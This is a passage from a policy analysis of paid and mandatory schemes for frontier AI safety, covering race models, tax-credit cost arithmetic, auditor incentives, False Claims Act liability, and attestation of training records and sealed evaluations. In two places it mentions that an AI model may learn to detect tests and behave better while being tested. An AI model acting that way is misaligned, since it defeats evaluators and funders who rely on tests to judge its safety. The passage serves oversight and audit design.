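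There are so few developers that a government could also examine every one before paying it. But the carbon storage credit, which has only ten large claimants, suggests that a government might not do so.

The worry that weak firms will join a programme to look better than they are probably applies less to the largest AI developers. Polls in the 1980s found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are each well known and have their own reputations to lose. The worry could still apply to smaller developers that wanted to share a label with them.

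Volkswagen's case applies most directly to AI, but behaviour that changes under testing is harder to investigate in an AI model. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected laboratory tests, so investigators could look for it in the code and ask who had ordered it. An AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone at the company intending it. Outsiders can do the equivalent of the road test by using a released model as ordinary customers, without telling the developer, but they can't do this with models that the company uses only internally.

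The closest precedent in size is the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which Arbel also cites. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who considers it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. Twice, the industry body passed a critical assessment of a member to the commission, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that stopped for repairs did not lose its market to a rival, as a frontier developer that paused might.

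## Which approach costs less for the safety it adds?

An AI safety scheme could pay only for real work and still waste money, as the carbon credits for Indian wind farms did. *Cost-effectiveness* here means a measure's cost divided by the safety it adds compared with doing nothing.

The cost to the government differs from the cost to society as a whole. The government's cost is what it spends on payments and inspection, minus any fines and clawbacks it collects. The cost to society includes the staff time and computing used for safety work, and some economic activity lost when taxes rise. The payment itself isn't a cost to society, because the developer gains what taxpayers lose.

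| Cost | Paid scheme | Mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Government and developer share it | Developer bears it |
| Payment | Government to developer | None |
| Raising taxes | For payments and inspection | For inspection only |
| Inspection | Participants only | Every developer covered |
| Compliance work | Applications and records | Reports, records and legal advice |
| Delayed or lost products | Usually small, since developers can decline | Possibly large |

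Ideally, "safety added" would mean expected harm avoided. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000 avoids $100 million of expected harm. But nobody can measure a change that small, so the examples here use added safety spending as a rough substitute.

### What a tax credit really buys

Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million, and the government gives it a 25% credit on the increase. The credit costs $10 million. If the developer would otherwise have stayed at $100 million, the government pays $0.25 for each added dollar of safety spending.

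Suppose the developer would have raised its safety spending to $125 million anyway and relabelled another $5 million of ordinary spending as safety work. The credit still costs $10 million, but only $10 million of the work is new, so the government pays $1 per added dollar. In general, if *c* is the credit rate and *a* is the share of the increase that is additional, the cost per added dollar is *c*/*a*. If a third of the increase were additional, roughly as in the Chinese research programme, a 25% credit would cost $0.75 per added dollar. If less than a quarter were additional, the government could save money by hiring outside researchers directly, provided they could do the same work.

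A credit on all safety spending, as in ARI's worked example, costs much more. At 25% of $140 million, it is $35 million, or $0.88 per added dollar in the good case and $3.50 in the bad one. Paying only for the increase avoids this extra cost, but a developer could game it by shifting spending between years. A developer that planned to spend $120 million every year could alternate between $100 million and $140 million, and collect $10 million every second year without doing any extra research.

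The calculation is different for society. If each dollar of tax costs the economy 30 cents in lost activity (an invented figure), the $10 million credit costs society $3 million on top of the cost of the work itself. A rule that produced the same work would avoid that $3 million. If inspection and paperwork cost the same under both approaches, the rule is cheaper for society unless it delays or blocks products worth more than $3 million.

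That is a low bar for companies of this size. For any developer above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, a $10 million credit is less than 2% of a year's revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in $10 million in under four and a half hours. If a rule caused a one-week delay to a product that brings in $2 billion a year, the company would lose or postpone about $38 million in sales. Some customers would buy later, and lost sales are only a rough measure of the cost to society. Still, delay could easily cost more than every other item in the table.

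### Rewards, punishments and pledges in a race

Formal models of AI races also focus on delay. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. If the winner skipped precautions, it loses its gains to a disaster with probability *p*. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

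If both developers skip precautions, they finish *s* times as fast but lose their winnings with probability *p*. Safety is better for developers as a group when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a safe developer loses the race to an unsafe one, so safe conduct spreads by itself only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the "dilemma zone" between them, developers skip precautions even though they would all do better if they all took them.

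In the model, a safe developer can give up some of its own speed to punish or reward a rival. It can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually worked at least as well as rewards. It could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target, whereas rewards helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. Rewards worked better when the giver lost a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more, such as when a developer gave up 1.5 units of speed to give a rival 3.

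Below the 33% threshold, however, strong punishment that cost little to impose stopped risk-taking that benefited developers as a group, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment the stronger one when the danger is clearly high.

This supports subsidies less strongly than it seems to. The rewards in the model come from competitors, so it doesn't test publicly funded ones. It also measures outcomes only by developers' earnings, which leaves out the harm a disaster would do to outsiders. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of an accident that would harm millions of people. Punishing unsafe developers would count as over-regulation in the model, but most governments would disagree.

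People may also be more reckless than these thresholds imply. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%. Those who were behind in the race did so more often than those who were ahead.

A later version of the model is closer to a voluntary scheme. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never agreed can take risks without punishment.

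Pledges of this kind beat unconditional punishment in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment slows the offender a lot but the punisher only a little, they allow useful risk-taking. They also reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone when punishment is inefficient, for example when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. The advantage was clearest at a risk of 60%. At 75% and 90%, developers mostly acted safely under either system. When sanctions were weak, some developers pledged and then cheated.

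Pledges work in the dilemma zone because developers that pledge take precautions only when their rival has pledged too. They race unsafely against anyone else, so a company can no longer win easily by refusing to pledge. This is less reassuring, because with frontier AI it would mean that careful companies became careless whenever a competitor didn't pledge.

Nobody pays the developers to pledge in this model either. A payment might lead more of them to pledge, including some that planned to cheat, so strong sanctions would matter even more.

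### Cheaper computing or certified safety

A subsidy that a developer can spend as it likes is the easiest kind to run, because nobody has to check what counts as safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied an example in their model of cheaper computing, where each developer divides its computing between performance and safety. Let α measure how quickly safety improves with more safety computing, β how quickly performance improves with more performance computing, and θ how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

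*c*<sup>α − θβ</sup>.

With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all computing improves the odds of safety by 19% if θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 16% if θ is 1.5. Among identical developers, cheaper computing therefore makes AI safer only if safety research keeps up with capability. Otherwise the government's subsidy makes AI more dangerous, and its cost per unit of added safety is meaningless because it adds no safety.

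In the model, an unconditional subsidy always works if it gives a single company so much that its rivals can't compete. That company no longer has to hurry and can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy to one company can make matters worse. The finding assumes that the company cares about winning the race and gains nothing from finishing it sooner. If the rivals have billions of dollars in revenue, the government would probably have to pay an enormous amount, and the result would be a monopoly.

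Conditions improve the bargain. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit are "probably much better" than simply changing prices. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises a follow-up by the same three researchers, compares three options:

- a discount on safety research
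- a discount on all spending, but only for developers whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough
- a penalty for developers that fail the audit

The certified discount, the penalty and the discount on safety research generally do more for safety than unconditional computing subsidies. The first two can be significantly more effective than the research discount, in both cost and added safety. The research discount pays for each hour of work, however little it achieves, whereas a developer that narrowly misses the certificate gets nothing. The certificate also depends on how safe the developer will be after it receives the subsidy, so a developer can't qualify on its past record and then do less for safety.

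One of the two better options is a payment and the other is a penalty, so on this evidence the condition matters more than whether the government pays developers or penalizes them. The penalty costs taxpayers less, though, because the government doesn't have to pay developers that pass. Developers might even welcome the penalty, since it would bind their rivals too.

### Paying for better inspectors

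Public money can also go to the people who check developers. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. A regulator that spends 1 unit on good staff and tools catches 60% of unsafe companies, and one that spends nothing catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be.

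In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies behave well when they face a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it invested. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies go back to skipping precautions.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. If the payment is 1.2 units, a good regulator whose companies act safely keeps 0.2 after costs. A bad regulator loses its payment when its companies take advantage of it, so it ends with nothing. Investing leaves a regulator better off whenever the payment is more than 1 unit.

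But the model assumes that the government always finds the unsafe companies that the regulator missed. If it finds them only with probability *q*, a bad regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and investing is profitable only if the payment is above 1/*q* units. The government has to pay more than 2 units if *q* is 50%, and more than 4 if it is 25%. A government that hires private inspectors because it can't inspect companies itself would therefore have to pay the most.

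Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that catches the same 60%. The government eliminated unsafe conduct from the dilemma zone, while the market left some because its regulators occasionally grew complacent. But the government kept punishing companies where the risk was low enough to be worth taking. When nobody knew the true risk, the market gave better results overall. Catching more than about 60% could even do harm, by stopping companies from taking risks that are worthwhile in the model.

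This objection to strict regulation weakens as accidents do more harm to outsiders. Once that harm reached around 20% of the benefit of having new AI sooner, over-regulation was no longer an important concern, and higher detection rates became worthwhile.

### Fines, subsidies and who pays for them

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy compares fines and subsidies directly, for everyday errors in AI products. When the firms that build on a model do the safety work, the amount they choose is proportional to

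(*L*/*P*)<sup>1/(1 + *e*)</sup>,

where *L* reflects what errors cost them, *P* is the price of safety work, and *e* measures how readily errors fall as they do more of it. A fine raises *L* and a subsidy lowers *P*. Doubling *L* has exactly the same effect as halving *P*. If *e* is 1, either one increases safety work by 41%.

A subsidy shifts some of the cost of safety work from firms to the government. Leaving aside anything the provider contributes, a firm that initially does $100 million of safety work would do $141 million if a subsidy halved the price. The government would pay half of that total, about $71 million, or $1.71 for each added dollar of work. Subsidizing half of the increase alone would cost about $21 million, or $0.50 per added dollar. A fine would produce the same work and cost the government only enforcement, but it would cut the firms' profits, which might slow their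 adoption of AI. Tsoy suggests that a government could finance part of a subsidy to the model's provider by taxing the companies that benefit from it, which would spare other taxpayers.

Which approach costs less also depends on how many companies comply. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models cooperation in general, without reference to AI developers. In the model, an institution spends money on each person it rewards or punishes. If each reward or punishment cost $10 million and four out of five AI developers complied, rewards would cost $40 million in total and punishments $10 million. If only one complied, rewards would cost $10 million and punishments $40 million. A reward scheme therefore becomes more expensive as more developers comply, while a punishment scheme becomes cheaper.

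In the model, a reward is roughly neutral for society if the recipient gains a dollar for each dollar spent. A punishment costs society twice, because the institution spends money and the offender loses money too. Real fines are less wasteful, since the government receives what the company pays. The model better fits a ban on selling an AI system, because nobody receives the revenue the company loses. If a fine and a ban would deter equally well, the fine should cost society less.

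### How mistakes in checking change the ranking

All these comparisons depend on how well somebody can tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct.

| Model | Incentive | Assumption about detection |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2020 | Rivals reward or punish each other | Each sees what the other did in the previous round |
| Han and colleagues, 2021 | Sanctions for broken pledges | Every breach comes to light |
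| Jensen and co-authors | Cheaper computing | Nobody checks how developers use it |
| *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* | Discounts or penalties | An auditor can tell from spending plans who will be safe enough |
| Bova and colleagues | Payments to private regulators | Good regulators catch 60%, and the government finds what they miss |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Rules, fines and subsidies | Perfect enforcement |
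| Nguyen and colleagues | Institutional rewards or punishments | No mistakes about who complied |

Han and colleagues say their 2020 results also hold if unsafe developers have only some chance of being caught and losing a round's earnings. This accounts for unsafe developers who escape detection, but not for developers who collect rewards while only pretending to be safe. Tsoy's results don't extend to catastrophes, the harms that worry governments most. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this field, notes that few researchers have tried to quantify the effects of AI regulation, and that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race. If several frontier developers can prosper side by side, the pressure to cut corners may be lower than these models suggest.

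A simple calculation shows how much mistakes in checking matter. Return to the developer that could do $40 million of extra safety work, and assume it would recover $30 million of that through better products. It needs $10 million to make the work worthwhile. The government offers a payment, *S*, if an auditor certifies the result. The auditor catches a share *d* of failures and wrongly rejects a share *r* of good work. A developer that does the work expects to receive (1 − *r*)*S*, and one that skips it expects (1 − *d*)*S*. Doing the work pays only if

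(*d* − *r*)*S* ≥ $10 million,

which has the same form as the earlier condition for deterring cheats with a fine.

| Failures caught | Good work rejected | Payment needed | Expected public cost | Cost per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $10 million | $10 million | $0.25 |
| 70% | 5% | $15.4 million | $14.6 million | $0.37 |
| 30% | 5% | $40 million | $38 million | $0.95 |
| 10% | 5% | $200 million | $190 million | $4.75 |

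If the government offered only $10 million and auditors caught 30% of failures, the developer would do better to skip the work. It would still receive $7 million on average from false clearances, and the public would get no added safety.

Given these figures, certified safety can cost more than research subsidies. The badly targeted credit, which went mostly to planned or relabelled work, cost $1 per added dollar. Certification costs more than that if auditors catch fewer than about 29% of failures. A government should therefore pay for certified results only where auditors can judge them at least moderately well. Where they can't, a narrow credit for work that is easy to identify, such as outside testing for weapons advice, may be better value.

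Rules also cost taxpayers less than payments once mistakes are counted. With 30% detection, a fine would have to be $40 million to produce the same work, but the government wouldn't have to pay it. An honest developer would expect to lose $2 million to wrongful fines, which is unfair but far less than the $38 million taxpayers would spend on the certified payment. The gap is narrower for society as a whole. If each dollar of tax causes 30 cents of lost economic activity, the payment costs society about $11 million, so a rule that caused more than about $11 million in extra delay would be the worse choice.

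The advantage disappears if the law caps fines as low as the state laws do. In this example, such a rule would cost little but add no safety, so a paid scheme could be better value even with a mediocre auditor.

Better auditing saves money under either approach. Raising the detection rate from 30% to 70% cuts the expected cost of the certified payment by about $23 million per developer and lowers the fine needed from $40 million to about $15 million. With five developers in a paid scheme, the government could spend up to $117 million on better auditors and tools before the improvement cost more than it saved.

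## Terms that would make a paid voluntary scheme auditable

Better auditors help a funder only if the contract lets them do their work. A law usually has to suit every company it covers, but a funder can write terms for a single commitment and refuse to pay a developer that rejects them. There is no such contract with a frontier developer to study, so the evidence for particular terms comes from US fraud law, an experiment with pollution auditors in India, and prototypes of technical records.

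### What to settle before anyone signs

The contract should start with a claim specific enough that an auditor could show it is false. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators mostly measure models and seldom verify companies' claims about them, partly because few of those claims are specific enough. Instead of promising "strong safeguards against biological misuse", a developer could promise that every model version available to customers will withstand 20 hours of attack by four qualified testers seeking weapons advice, and will refuse no more than 3% of legitimate biology questions.

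The contract should also specify the evidence that would prove the claim: who attacks the model, how many attempts they get, what counts as a success, and how to score a test in which the model cheats. Otherwise the two sides will argue about the scoring once they know which method favours them. Precise terms don't guarantee that the money buys the right thing, because a developer could meet this target and still neglect its defences against cyberattacks.

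The scheme also needs a baseline so that the funder doesn't pay for work the developer had already planned. Last year's performance is easy to verify but may be far too low a baseline. In AISI's tests, resistance to attack rose from minutes to hours within six months without a subsidy. If a developer's current model withstands seven hours of attack and its engineers already expect the next one to withstand 12, a funder using a seven-hour baseline would pay for five hours of improvement that the developer expected to make without the payment.

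The funder could ask for the developer's internal plans and budgets from before the scheme was announced, use them as a baseline, and pay only for results beyond it. This works less well if legislators debate the subsidy for a year first, because developers have time to write modest plans. Companies also change their plans for honest reasons. Without a good comparison group to correct these errors, a baseline can reduce waste but not eliminate it.

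A minimum term and a notice period stop a developer from dropping a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The contract might run for two years and require six months' notice, which would give an auditor time to examine the records before access ends. The right to inspect records from the paid period should continue after the developer leaves. But courts are often reluctant to force a company to carry out a contract when money would compensate the other side, so a developer that badly wants to leave can probably pay to do so.

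The model will also change during those two years. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A contract could apply this by suspending the certificate whenever the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards, until someone repeats the relevant tests.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as Illinois's act allows. The best evidence on changing this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left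 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, which was less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

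Audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of re-checks were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut that to about 5%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

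The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that the changes support each other. Higher pay without re-checks might just reward auditors for the same false reports, and re-checks are weaker if auditors still need the plant to rehire them.

The new system did not end false reporting either. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, but re-checks found 14% in that range. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution auditors can use the same instrument at the same chimney, but two teams attacking an AI model may honestly get different results. That would make it harder to link an AI auditor's pay to accuracy.

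A separate part of the experiment suggests that more frequent inspections alone achieve less. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues give preliminary results for plants where government inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more of these plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections had little effect because punishment was still several steps away.

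An AI funder could copy the Gujarat system by setting aside part of its budget for auditors. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy, and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no model because there is so little evidence. An insurer would be a good employer for an auditor because it wants an accurate estimate of the losses it covers, but it has less reason to care about a catastrophe whose costs would far exceed the policy's limit.

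Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. If four organisations are qualified to audit a developer and three are ruled out because they recently worked for it, only one is left. The funder may also want favourable results from a programme it created, so an independent body should run the draw and receive the auditor's report at the same time as the funder.

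### Access while the scheme runs

Auditors who rely on a developer's goodwill have a reason to soften their conclusions, because the developer could respond to a harsh report by denying them access to its next model. A contract that guarantees access for its full term reduces this pressure. It should give the auditor unredacted records and private interviews with staff, both of the auditor's choosing, and list anything off limits. If the developer refuses a request for something not on that list, the auditor should report the refusal and the funder should withhold payment.

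Auditors in the Gujarat experiment arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the day. An AI auditor can avoid this with unannounced checks, buying access to a model as an ordinary customer and repeating a few tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that giving auditors special treatment would also spoil a test of whether a company notices misuse spread across several accounts. Such tests can break a company's terms of use, so the contract should permit them and protect the testers from legal action.

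Auditors can't check internal models through customer accounts, and they can't ask to see a model they don't know exists. Employees may be the only people who can report such a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* describes a section on employers that retaliate against staff in the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the federal government. A funder could go further and require the developer to protect contractors and to cancel any confidentiality agreement that would prevent someone from reporting a breach.

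The False Claims Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and share what it recovers. *Using the False Claims Act to Remedy Tax-Expenditure Fraud* (Ayres and McGuire, 2016) puts the share at 15% to 25% if the government joins the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. If a court awarded $48 million against a developer, the employee who brought the case would receive between $7.2 million and $14.4 million. That is a strong incentive for most people, although someone whose company shares are worth more might still keep quiet.

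### Records that nobody can rewrite later

An auditor who arrives in December needs to know that the developer has not rewritten its March records since then. A cryptographic *fingerprint*, or hash, can establish this. In March, the developer runs each record through a standard program that produces a short string of characters, the fingerprint. The developer files the fingerprint with the funder and keeps the record private. Changing a single letter of the record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the record. In December, the auditor runs the record through the same program and checks that the result matches the fingerprint on file.

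*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts about a training run that a developer could sign and attach to the finished model's fingerprint. They include the versions of the data and code, the chip type, the start and end times, and a fingerprint of the training log. This link prevents a developer from presenting the records of a carefully trained model as those of another model.

A matching fingerprint shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. To find out, a checker can repeat part of the computation. In *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist divides a run into segments and saves the model at the start and end of each. At regular intervals, the scientist combines the fingerprints of these saved copies into one and files it publicly. A random draw then selects which segments to check, using a number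 that did not exist when the scientist filed the fingerprint. The checker repeats those segments and compares the results with the saved copies. *OVIG* (2026) explains that, in a similar system, filing first prevents the company from altering its records once it knows which ones the checker will examine.

The number of segments to repeat depends on how much of the record might be false. If a share *x* of the segments is false, and the checker repeats *k* of them and recognises every false one, the chance of finding at least one is

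1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 10% of segments are false, repeating 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%. Random re-checks are therefore likely to expose widespread fabrication but would probably miss fabrication confined to a single afternoon.

Repeated computations also don't match exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that differences in hardware and software alter the numbers slightly, so a different fingerprint after a re-run "proves nothing". *SciCheck* instead measures the gap between the repeated and saved results, relative to how much the model changed during that segment. The contract would have to specify how large a gap counts as a failure.

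A developer might also join genuine segments from several training runs and present them as one run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that running tests that use little compute on every segment would catch this better than repeating a few segments in full. None of these methods would reveal a training run for which the developer filed no records. To detect such runs, chips could save occasional snapshots of the models they are training, which an auditor could compare with the declared runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated in June 2025 that this was one to five years away.

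### Reports from the hardware

Some recent chips can report which program they ran. The program runs in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change through ordinary software. When the program starts, the chip produces a signed report containing the program's fingerprint. An auditor can check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the fingerprint with the approved program's.

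*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends these reports to the data and the model. Its software takes a fingerprint of each piece of data as the program reads it, so a report could show that a developer trained a particular model on a particular set of safety examples without revealing the model or the examples. A working version with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip slowed common tasks by less than 11%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that, on a machine with eight newer chips, sealed computing made running a well-configured model about 1% to 3% slower and training 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they assumed that the seal was secure without testing it.

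Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least on one machine. Training a frontier model takes far more machines, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* found in April 2026 that hardware reports did not yet exist at that scale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the seal also protects less well against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. A guarded data centre gives a cloud customer some protection against this, but it may not protect an auditor, because the guards may work for the company under audit. The most important tests should therefore run on hardware that neither the developer nor the auditor controls alone.

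A sealed environment can also keep a test secret from the developer and a model secret from the auditor. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small version that works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts up and proves with a signed report that it is running the agreed software.
2. The auditor sends in the test questions and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted.
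3. The environment decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. It publishes a signed report linking that score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
5. Later, a customer can receive proof that an answer came from the model that took the test.

The developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, and it can't send one model to the auditor and a different one to customers who check. But Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated this only with a compressed, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is far smaller than a frontier model. It ran on ordinary processors at about a hundredth of the speed of a standard AI chip. They expected a version on suitable AI chips to need perhaps five times the usual resources, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest it could need less.

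Everyone involved still has to trust the company that made the hardware. Sealing the test also doesn't fix poorly chosen questions or prevent a model from behaving better when it detects that it is being tested. For now, a funder could reasonably require filed fingerprints, which need only ordinary software, and try sealed tests for short sets of questions. It should not make payment depend on hardware reports for an entire frontier training run.

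### Holding back money and punishing lies

The funder should hold back most of the payment until the audit is complete. Medicare paid doctors first and found out later that many couldn't prove they qualified. A small developer may need some money in advance to pay for the work, but a company with billions in revenue does not.

The contract also needs a clawback clause in case the audit misses a false claim, with a further penalty because repayment alone does not deter cheating. In the United States, the False Claims Act already provides such a penalty. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Department of Justice's *FCA Primer* (2011) explains that "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a developer couldn't protect itself by keeping bad test results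 from its executives.

The U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) suits grants well because a duty to pay the government can arise from a grant agreement or from keeping an overpayment. A developer that learned after the final payment that its model had never met the target, and knowingly kept the money, could therefore be liable even if its original claim was honest. The law also gives companies a reason to report their own violations. Under another part of the U.S. Code (2020), a court can reduce the damages if the company reports what it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any case has begun, and cooperates fully.

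To create liability, a false statement generally has to be *material*, meaning it could influence the payment. The contract should state which promises the payment depends on, to make materiality easier to prove. Precise claims also help, because a developer accused of lying about "strong safeguards" could argue that it honestly thought they were strong.

Tax credits lack this protection because the act excludes claims made under the federal tax code. Judge Kravitz explained in *United States of America Ex Rel. Michael Lissack v. Sakura* (2004) that, before Congress added the exclusion in 1986, courts had held that the Internal Revenue Service, not private individuals, should decide which tax violations to pursue. Another law bars lawsuits to collect taxes unless the Treasury and the Attorney General approve.

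In that case, Michael Lissack accused a financial firm of fraud involving tax-exempt bonds. He argued that he was trying to recover excess interest the government had paid, not unpaid tax. The court still applied the exclusion and dismissed his claim, because the firm's statements were false only if it had broken the tax code, and because the tax agency could recover the same money itself.

A $10 million grant and a $10 million tax credit cost the government the same, but only the grant makes a dishonest company liable for threefold damages and lets an employee sue it on the government's behalf. Under ARI's credit, an employee who knew that the company had relabelled its spending could only report it to the tax agency and perhaps earn a reward. This is a strong reason to prefer a grant for a scheme that relies on insiders to expose lies.

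It is less clear whether the act would cover Arbel's credit for customers who buy certified AI. Ayres and McGuire argue that the act should cover people who defraud taxpayers of money that the tax system subsidises. On that theory, a developer that got its certificate by deception might be liable for the credits its customers claimed. But Ayres and McGuire discuss two cases that appear to reject their theory, and McGuire has tested it himself as a plaintiff, so a funder shouldn't count on it. The act covers claims for money or property, so it probably wouldn't apply to a developer that lied to gain protection from lawsuits.

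Holding back payment weakens the threefold damages, because the government loses nothing on money it has not paid. A contract should therefore include its own penalty for deception discovered before payment. The developer could secure this penalty with a bank guarantee, which the funder could collect without first winning a lawsuit. Gujarat's regulator sometimes requires a similar guarantee from polluting plants.

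### One commitment, from claim to payment

Suppose a developer promises the 20 hours of resistance and the 3% limit on wrongful refusals. Its current model resists for seven hours, and before the scheme it planned to reach 12. The extra work would cost the developer $10 million more than it expects to earn from the improvement. The funder offers $16 million and pays for the auditors separately.

| Time | Developer | Funder and auditors |
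|---|---|---|
| Signing | Commits for two years and provides a $20 million guarantee | Pay $4 million and draw an auditor at random |
| Months 1 to 12 | Improves safeguards and files fingerprints of its test logs and model versions | Inspect records and interview staff |
| Month 12 | Submits one version for a single registered attempt | Attack the model for 20 hours and test for wrongful refusals |
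| Months 13 to 24 | Maintains the safeguards and reports changes | Make unannounced checks and have a second team repeat some tests |
| Month 24 | Signs a final statement of compliance | Pay the remaining $12 million or reclaim the $4 million |
| Three years afterwards | Keeps all records | Recover money if new evidence shows that the claim was false |

The model passes in month 12. In month 17, the second team buys access as an ordinary customer and breaks the safeguards in three hours. The auditor asks for the records of what customers were using, checks them against the filed fingerprints, and finds that the developer switched off a filter in month 15 after customers complained about it. If the developer reported the change promptly, it has 60 days under the contract to restore the protection and retake the test. If it hid the change, it loses all $16 million and the guarantee.

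The guarantee matters because auditors are much better at finding poor work than at finding lies. Suppose they wrongly fail 5% of good work but never mistake it for deception. An honest developer then expects to receive $15.2 million, or $5.2 million after paying for the work. A dishonest developer skips the work and fabricates evidence of it.

| Chance of detecting deception | Honest developer's expected gain | Dishonest developer's, without guarantee | Dishonest developer's, with guarantee |
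|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.2 million | $14.4 million | $12.4 million |
| 40% | $5.2 million | $9.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 70% | $5.2 million | $4.8 million | −$9.2 million |

Without the guarantee, auditors must detect at least 68% of deception for honesty to pay better, and the guarantee lowers that threshold to 30%. Possible damages under the False Claims Act would lower it further. Nobody has measured how often random re-checks, filed fingerprints and protected employees would expose deception at an AI company, so the funder can't be sure of reaching even 30%. The funder could ask for a larger guarantee, but a developer that feared a mistaken finding of fraud might then refuse to sign.

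### Which terms a law could use too

Most of these terms would work equally well in a law. The Gujarat experiment tested its audit system on plants that were legally required to undergo audits.

| Term | Could a mandate use it? |
|---|---|
| Precise claim and agreed evidence | Yes, though legislators or regulators would have to write a standard for everyone |
| Baseline | Not needed to set a payment |
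| Minimum term and notice | Not needed, since a company can't resign from a law |
| Records, interviews and unannounced checks | Yes |
| Protection for employees | Yes |
| Random choice of auditor, central pool and re-checks | Yes |
| Fingerprints, hardware reports and sealed tests | Yes |
| Payment held back until the audit | No, but a regulator could withhold permission to sell the model |
| Clawback | No |
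| Further penalties | Yes, without the developer's consent |

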